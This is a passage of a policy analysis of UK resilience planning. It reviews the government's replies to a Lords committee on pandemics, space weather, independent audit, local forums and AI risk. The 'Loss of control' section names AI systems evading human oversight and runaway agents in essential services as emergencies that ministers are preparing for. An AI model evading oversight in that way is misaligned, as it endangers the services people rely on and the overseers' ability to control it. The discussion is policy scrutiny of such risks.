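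The committee was also worried about deliberate and accidental releases of pathogens. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and in 1971 a smallpox leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory infected people fishing on the Aral Sea. Advances in synthetic biology have since made it easier to recreate known viruses and to make bacteria more dangerous. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, said there was no oversight of "dual-use" research, meaning work with beneficial purposes that someone could also use to cause harm.

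In Recommendation 18, the committee asked the government to renew and implement the strategy, incorporate the lessons of Covid-19, publish an implementation plan alongside it and give both Houses time to debate it. The Cabinet Office accepted the recommendation and promised a new strategy in 2022. It discussed consultation, new technology and the lessons of the pandemic, but did not mention the implementation plan or the debates. The plan was arguably the most important part of the request, because the committee's main objection to the old strategy was that nobody had carried it out.

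Ministers missed the deadline for publishing the biological security strategy. In January 2023 Baroness Neville-Rolfe told the House of Lords that it would appear later that year, and the government published it in June. The strategy aimed to make the UK resilient to a spectrum of biological threats by 2030, and kept the 2018 structure of understanding, preventing, detecting and responding to them. Its commitments included a "Biothreats Radar" to monitor threats, a council to bring together government, industry and academics, and a lead minister who would report to Parliament. The last commitment addressed what another parliamentary committee had called "a striking absence of strategic leadership".

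The BCI, a professional body for business continuity, reports in *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) that the 2026 register still ranks a pandemic as one of the two most severe risks, along with the loss of drinking water, both with a high likelihood and a potentially catastrophic impact.

### Severe space weather

A solar storm is a simpler case because it is an event. The sun throws out radiation and charged particles, which can disrupt satellites and radio signals and drive large electrical currents through power lines, pipelines and railway tracks. The largest storm on record, the Carrington Event, struck in 1859, when there was little for it to damage. A modern equivalent could last up to two weeks. Damaged transformers could take weeks or months to repair, and satellite navigation could fail, along with the emergency services' communications, which rely on it.

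The House of Lords committee reported that the UK would probably have 12 hours between seeing a solar eruption and feeling its effects. Forecasters would learn the storm's polarity, which determines how badly it affects the Earth, only 15 to 30 minutes before it arrived. The committee concluded that general resilience was the best defence, since nobody can predict such storms accurately or prevent all the damage. It made no recommendation specific to space weather, but suggested that its proposals for informing the public would help.

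The government did not mention space weather in its reply either, so only the general arrangements apply. Recommendation 17 called for separate crisis plans for major risks. The Cabinet Office replied that severe flooding already had one and that officials were writing another for pandemics. For most other risks, it preferred to use the central plan for managing any national emergency, adjusted as needed. It also argued that capabilities built around the consequences that different risks share give some protection against unforeseen risks.

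This is a reasonable approach to the aftermath of a solar storm, when responders would face power cuts and transport failures much like those from other causes. It is less convincing for the warning period, because grid operators and airlines could not work out what to do in half an hour and would need detailed instructions beforehand. In September 2021, six months before the reply, the government had published a preparedness strategy for severe space weather, which committed it to improving forecasting, strengthening essential infrastructure and ensuring a quick response. The reply does not mention this strategy, so its silence is weak evidence that the government neglected the risk.

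### AI as a chronic risk

In a House of Lords debate in January 2023, soon after the response, Neville-Rolfe gave climate change and artificial intelligence as examples of the "chronic risks and vulnerabilities" the government was working on. She said such risks pose continuous challenges to communities, the economy and security, and need a different kind of response from acute risks such as flooding or terrorism. She also described AI as a possible tool for spotting vulnerabilities.

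The 2023 register followed this classification, listing AI as a chronic risk while acknowledging that advances in AI also affected acute risks. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2025 register also refers to AI as a chronic risk, and that the government had included it in the chronic risks analysis.

Cave's argument gives this classification some support, as does Beard's complaint about short-term thinking. Many of AI's likely effects, on jobs, public trust or the complexity of essential services, would build up gradually and have no obvious starting date. But Cave wanted analysts to consider AI's effect on every serious outcome, not to list slow-moving risks separately. A chronic entry can isolate AI from other risks as effectively as an acute one. The rule introduced with the 2026 register, that departments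 must show how chronic risks worsen acute ones, is closer to what he proposed.

Some of that interaction is already visible. Defence Online linked the 2026 update to AI making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common. In this case AI worsens an acute risk, but the risk is still a cyber attack.

In July 2026 the government set out five scenarios for AI in 2030, ranging from a "slow burn" to a "take-off". An official quoted in the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* hoped that departments would use them as a "shared baseline" for long-term planning. A set of scenarios suits the uncertainty that Thornhill described better than a single forecast would. But these scenarios are for testing policy, and a local emergency planner would still need to know what a serious AI incident might look like and who would respond.

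### Loss of control

The chronic label is hardest to defend for loss of control, in which an AI system evades human oversight, because this could happen suddenly and responders might have to act within hours. Jarvis was asked in a parliamentary question in February 2026 whether the next register would include such scenarios. He replied that officials kept all the register's risks under review to make sure they had the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning, and pointed out that AI was among the chronic risks.

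In March, Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, answered a related question about how departments were coordinating their preparations. He said that many experts took the possibility of losing control of advanced AI seriously, and that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, was researching it (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Such research is not itself a planning scenario, though it could eventually support one.

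By October the government was treating the danger more like an acute risk. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers named loss of control as a risk to essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and said they would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with it. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. A major incident of this kind "could play out quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

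That is the best argument for classifying AI as an acute risk, and it is compatible with the argument for classifying it as chronic. AI's gradual effects on work and politics need long-term policy, while a runaway agent in a hospital network needs an emergency plan, a lead department and people who have practised using the plan. In effect the government now treats AI as both, although the public documents classify it as chronic.

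The October announcement also revived the idea of reporting near misses, which ministers had turned down for operators of essential services in 2022. The Cabinet Office now plans to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses involving AI, so that others can learn from them quickly. It has yet to settle the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to report.

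## Responsibility, spending and independent scrutiny, from the reply to the Resilience Framework

In 2021 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat could not audit departments' plans, so each department judged for itself whether its plans were good enough. The House of Lords committee found it hard to learn who sat on the nine expert groups that reviewed some of the risk assessments. Some agencies in the natural hazards group lacked the security clearance to see everything they were supposed to check. Roger Hargreaves, the secretariat's director, told the committee that finding a way to "inject some independent challenge" was probably his highest priority for the next assessment.

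### The case for an independent office

Several witnesses wanted a dedicated minister or agency for resilience. Sir Oliver Letwin, who had been a minister for national resilience, thought neither would work. He argued that no such minister would have the rank to make the Chancellor and the Prime Minister spend money on possible future emergencies instead of current problems. He wanted an independent body with powers set out in law.

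Recommendation 2 was to create an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, a public body at arm's length from ministers, led by a new Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would assess the country's resilience, set standards and audit preparations against them. It could commission research and convene temporary expert groups, and a permanent council of experts would challenge and guide it. It would keep a digital library of lessons from major exercises and emergencies, open to officials, local responders, the devolved administrations and parliamentarians.

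This office's work would have been the basis for the spending target in recommendation 3, the standards in recommendation 24, the yearly audits in recommendation 25 and the preparedness benchmark for local forums in recommendation 28. Without the office, the government could agree with all four "in principle" and still leave departments to assess themselves.

The office could not have forced a department to spend money or rewrite a plan. It would have had influence by publishing its findings, much as the Climate Change Committee does on climate policy. Letwin's worry about money also applies, since the government would presumably have set the office's budget, but the office could have embarrassed ministers with audits that cost little.

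In its reply, the Cabinet Office agreed that accountability should be stronger, but said a new body risked "unintentionally diminishing the accountability of those most responsible for managing risk". This is a fair objection to letting outsiders set the standards, because a department that met them and still failed in a crisis could blame whoever wrote them. The objection is weak against an audit, since the department would stay in charge of its plan and auditors would report to Parliament on the plan's quality.

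Ministers also said that they already monitored preparedness through regular horizon scanning, but this does not test whether anyone is ready for the risks it finds. They promised to reconsider the office and the Chief Risk Officer after the Crisis Capabilities Review and the public inquiry into Covid-19 had finished. The review was an internal study of the government's crisis structures, led by Matthew Rycroft, the most senior official at the Home Office. The inquiry's first report was more than two years away.

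### Ministers, exercises and Parliament

Recommendation 1 was that the government should restore the ministerial subcommittee that had signed off the 2019 risk assessment, or set up an equivalent. The government accepted this and said it had already created a National Security Council subcommittee called National Security Ministers. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, the senior minister in the Cabinet Office, would chair its discussions of resilience.

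Officials had drafted a common framework for checking departments' crisis plans and intended to pilot an approach to public sector preparedness during 2022. This would have made the government's checks on itself more consistent, but it did not provide the outside audit the committee wanted.

In recommendation 27, the committee proposed that every plan should state how often officials would rehearse it. It wanted ministers and senior officials to take part, and the government to publish the lessons and check progress after one, two and five years. The government agreed that every contingency plan should specify the type and timing of its exercises, and promised to revive a National Exercising Programme. It also agreed that officials should track the lessons, but did not promise to publish them.

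Baroness Brinton, the Liberal Democrats' health spokesperson in the Lords during the pandemic, later listed seven exercises and reports on infectious disease from 2015 to 2018. She said a doctor, Moosa Qureshi, had needed a series of legal challenges to obtain and publish them. One of them, Exercise Alice, dealt with MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, so officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak several years before Covid-19. Without publication, few people outside government could ask what officials had done with the lessons.

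Recommendation 25 called for a yearly debate on the NSRA in both Houses and a new joint committee of MPs and peers with access to the assessment. The government agreed to the debate. It said it would welcome scrutiny by a joint committee but did not offer to help set one up or say whether its members could see the classified document. It postponed its answer on renaming the secretariat (recommendation 26) until the Crisis Capabilities Review was complete.

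### The spending target

Lord Ricketts, a former National Security Adviser, told the House of Lords committee that departments spend money on what is happening now and rarely on what might happen. He thought the Treasury encouraged this. The committee also blamed discounting, the method the Treasury uses to compare present costs with future benefits. A benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years counts as *B* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate. At the Treasury's standard rate of 3.5% a year, a benefit 20 years away counts for about half its value.

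Discounting is probably a smaller obstacle than the committee thought. A project that prevents a £10 billion disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year saves an expected £100 million a year, or £2 billion over 20 years. Discounting reduces this to about £1.4 billion, so the project would still be worth doing at a cost of £1 billion. The estimate of likelihood matters much more. If the true chance is 0.1% a year, the discounted saving falls to about £140 million and the project looks like a waste of money. Letwin made a stronger criticism when he said that this kind of calculation did not suit rare, extreme events, for which estimates of likelihood are often little better than guesses.

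The committee wanted a flexible spending target based on the capabilities that the new office judged necessary. It also wanted a "depreciation register" to show which critical infrastructure was ageing. The government agreed with the principle of "investing in resilience" and promised to explore the subject in its forthcoming strategy. It gave no reason for avoiding a target, though it could reasonably have objected that a target measures how much departments spend rather than how ready they are, and that they might meet it by relabelling existing budgets.

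### Local resilience forums

The committee wanted local resilience forums to have a legal basis and clearer duties. If the forums took a larger part in responding to emergencies, the government would also need to deal with their training and legal liability. The Cabinet Office left the question to a review of the Civil Contingencies Act, which it published on 1 April 2022, two weeks after the reply.

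The government offered the forums £7.5 million a year, the same amount it had spent on a one-year pilot in 2021–22. Divided equally, this would give each of England's 38 forums just under £200,000, enough to pay for only a few planners, on top of what councils and the emergency services already contribute.

Ministers accepted one request on information outright, for standard templates that local forums could use in their own risk assessments. The committee also proposed a new twice-yearly forum, but ministers relied instead on workshops and existing calls with the chairs of local forums. They said they already shared information with local forums by default, including on the consequences of security threats.

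Baroness Twycross, who chaired the London Resilience Forum, gave a different account to the House of Lords in January 2023. She said local forums often had to plan for risks without seeing the government's assumptions, or without knowing the basis for them. She wanted departments to have a legal duty to share information, as local responders already did.

### The Resilience Framework

Ministers published the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Framework* (2022) on 19 December 2022, nine months after the reply. Several peers took it for a preliminary to the promised National Resilience Strategy, but Baroness Neville-Rolfe explained that it was the strategy under a new name. It set out plans to 2030, based on three principles:

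- Everyone involved needs a shared understanding of the risks.
- Prevention is better than cure wherever it is possible.
- Resilience is a task for the whole of society.

The Resilience Framework's main changes to central government were a head of resilience, a Resilience Directorate in the Cabinet Office and a new ministerial subcommittee. Ministers also promised a UK Resilience Academy, developed from the Emergency Planning College. They said that by 2025 they would clarify who was responsible for each risk in the NSRA, survey the public every year on risk and preparedness, and make an annual statement to Parliament on civil contingencies risk and the government's performance.

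Some of the reorganisation had already happened. The Cabinet Office (2023) says it split its resilience work in September 2022. The Resilience Directorate took on long-term preparedness, and a COBR Unit, named after the government's emergency briefing rooms, handled immediate crises.

| Subject of the recommendation | What happened to it in the Framework |
|---|---|
| Ministerial subcommittee (1) | Fulfilled, with a subcommittee dedicated to resilience |
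| Independent office and Chief Risk Officer (2) | Dropped in favour of a head of resilience inside government |
| Spending target and depreciation register (3) | Dropped, although prevention became a principle |
| Legal status of local forums (6) | Changed to reforms of their leadership, accountability and integration with other local bodies |
| Information for local forums (7, 9, 28) | Partly fulfilled through a general commitment to share more about risk |
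| Funding for local forums (8) | Fulfilled only as far as the funding already announced |
| Standards and outside audit (24, 25) | Changed to clearer responsibilities for each risk, without an outside auditor |
| Yearly debate on the NSRA (25) | Changed to an annual statement |
| New name for the secretariat (26) | Overtaken by the reorganisation |
| Exercises (27) | Partly fulfilled through the revived National Exercising Programme |

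The change from a debate on the NSRA to a ministerial statement on progress meant that members would respond to what the minister chose to report, instead of discussing the government's assessment of the risks. Lord Harris of Haringey, who chaired the National Preparedness Commission, warned in the House of Lords that the statement could become formulaic, and asked for an annual debate on it in both Houses.

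The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, found "much to commend" in the Framework. It particularly welcomed the promise that every risk, including complex and catastrophic ones, would have a clear owner. It thought this would be a major improvement if the government did it thoroughly and involved outside experts. The committee had asked for similar outside involvement.

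### The debate of January 2023

Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords on 12 January 2023 that the Framework was "a good start" but "shy about our suggestion of independent challenge". He said the risk of complacency remained without such challenge. Lord Robertson, a former Defence Secretary who had also sat on the committee, thought ministers had addressed both secrecy and the lack of outside challenge. He thought Parliament's job was to make sure they acted.

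Arbuthnot also doubted that the Treasury had accepted the case for prevention. He found something "ominous" in the Framework's statement that the Treasury would "continue to ensure" value for money in investment decisions. He did not object to value for money, but the committee had wanted the Treasury to change its approach, and the word "continue" suggested that it wouldn't. Viscount Thurso, another member, added that resilience requires spare capacity, some of which the country will never use. A department under pressure to be efficient will tend to cut that spare capacity.

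Other peers looked for ways to restore the independent element. Lord Browne of Ladyton and Lord Rees suggested a body modelled on the Climate Change Committee. Lord Berkeley, who summarised the government's position as "we'll talk about it a bit more", wanted progress on the committee's recommendations to be monitored by the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which rated major government projects with a traffic-light system. But he also said that a new communications system for the emergency services had been on the authority's list for nine years and still did not work, so publishing a poor rating does not guarantee action.

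Neville-Rolfe confirmed that the government had chosen not to create a new body. In her view, Parliament's existing committees were the most effective way to hold departments to account. She said ministers were strengthening the lead department model and had already appointed the head of resilience. The appointment seemed to surprise the opposition spokesperson. Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the committee, had complained earlier in the debate that the post would lack "any teeth" for challenging departments, and Neville-Rolfe didn't describe any new powers to address this.

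As an example of independent challenge, she said that the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster would chair the next UK Resilience Forum. A forum chaired by the responsible minister is not independent of that minister, though its outside members can criticise the government at the meeting. She said that departments were responsible for investing to address their own risks and that the Framework would make resilience part of almost all policymaking. She could not commit to an infrastructure register but would keep the idea under review. Arbuthnot replied that without a register the government would not know when it needed to spend.

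### The Covid-19 Inquiry and the Action Plan

In September 2023, Lord Harris asked ministers for the date of the annual statement, which had still not been made (House of Lords, *UK Government Resilience Framework Debate*, 2023). Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, delivered it to the Commons on 4 December. The speech (Cabinet Office, 2023) came with a paper on progress since the Framework. It is unclear whether either House has held the yearly debate on the NSRA that the government accepted in 2022. The January 2023 debate was about the committee's report.

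In July 2024 the Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, on preparedness, reached much the same conclusion as the Lords. It recommended an independent statutory body to advise on and assess preparations for emergencies that affect the whole of society. It also recommended that the government stop using the lead department model for such emergencies and put the Cabinet Office in charge. This weakens the government's 2022 argument that a new body would diminish accountability. When a pandemic disrupts schools, hospitals and businesses at once, no single department is clearly responsible for the whole risk, so there is less accountability to diminish.

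The government responded in January 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025). By then Labour was in power and carrying out its own resilience review. That review led to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2025), which Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, presented to Parliament on 8 July 2025 as the government's "strategic approach to resilience". The plan's three objectives are to assess continuously how resilient the country is, to help the whole of society prepare and to strengthen the public sector's own resilience system.

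The government now intends to convene a series of panels of outside experts to examine its plans for the gravest crises that affect the whole system and recommend improvements, according to the Cabinet Office's July 2026 progress report. Officials ran a pilot in December 2025 but had not launched the full programme by July 2026. The panels are the closest the government has come to the audit that the committee proposed, but the Cabinet Office designed the programme and convenes them. It has not said that the panels will publish their findings. Nor has it promised them a basis in law, so a future government could stop convening them without asking Parliament.

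Internal checks have also become tougher. Officials assess 23 national response capabilities against planning assumptions drawn from the reasonable worst-case scenarios. In 2026 the government set up a dedicated team to challenge the results, with support from the Government Office for Science. The Cabinet Office says it has strengthened its leadership in whole-system emergencies, though lead departments remain the basis of the system. In 2025 it merged the Resilience Directorate and the COBR Unit into the COBR Directorate, reversing the 2022 split.

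The government has followed the committee's advice on exercises more closely. Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in UK history, involved central departments, the devolved governments and local forums over three main days. Its early findings informed a pandemic strategy published in March 2026, and officials aim to produce a full report in winter 2026. A national exercise on defending the UK is due in 2027. The government also publishes a regular digest of lessons from exercises and emergencies, which partly provides the library that the committee wanted.

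Local forums have gained more leadership but no new legal status. Under a programme that began in April 2025, the government is paying for reforms in Northumbria, Cumbria, Greater Manchester, Suffolk and London, with a further £3.5 million for 2026–27. Each area is to have a Chief Resilience Officer, and by July 2026 only one post was vacant. The government has also piloted having forums review each other's work, following a recommendation from the Grenfell Tower Inquiry. A new review of the Civil Contingencies Act, due to report in March 2027, will consider changes to the law on local responders and what role mayors should play.
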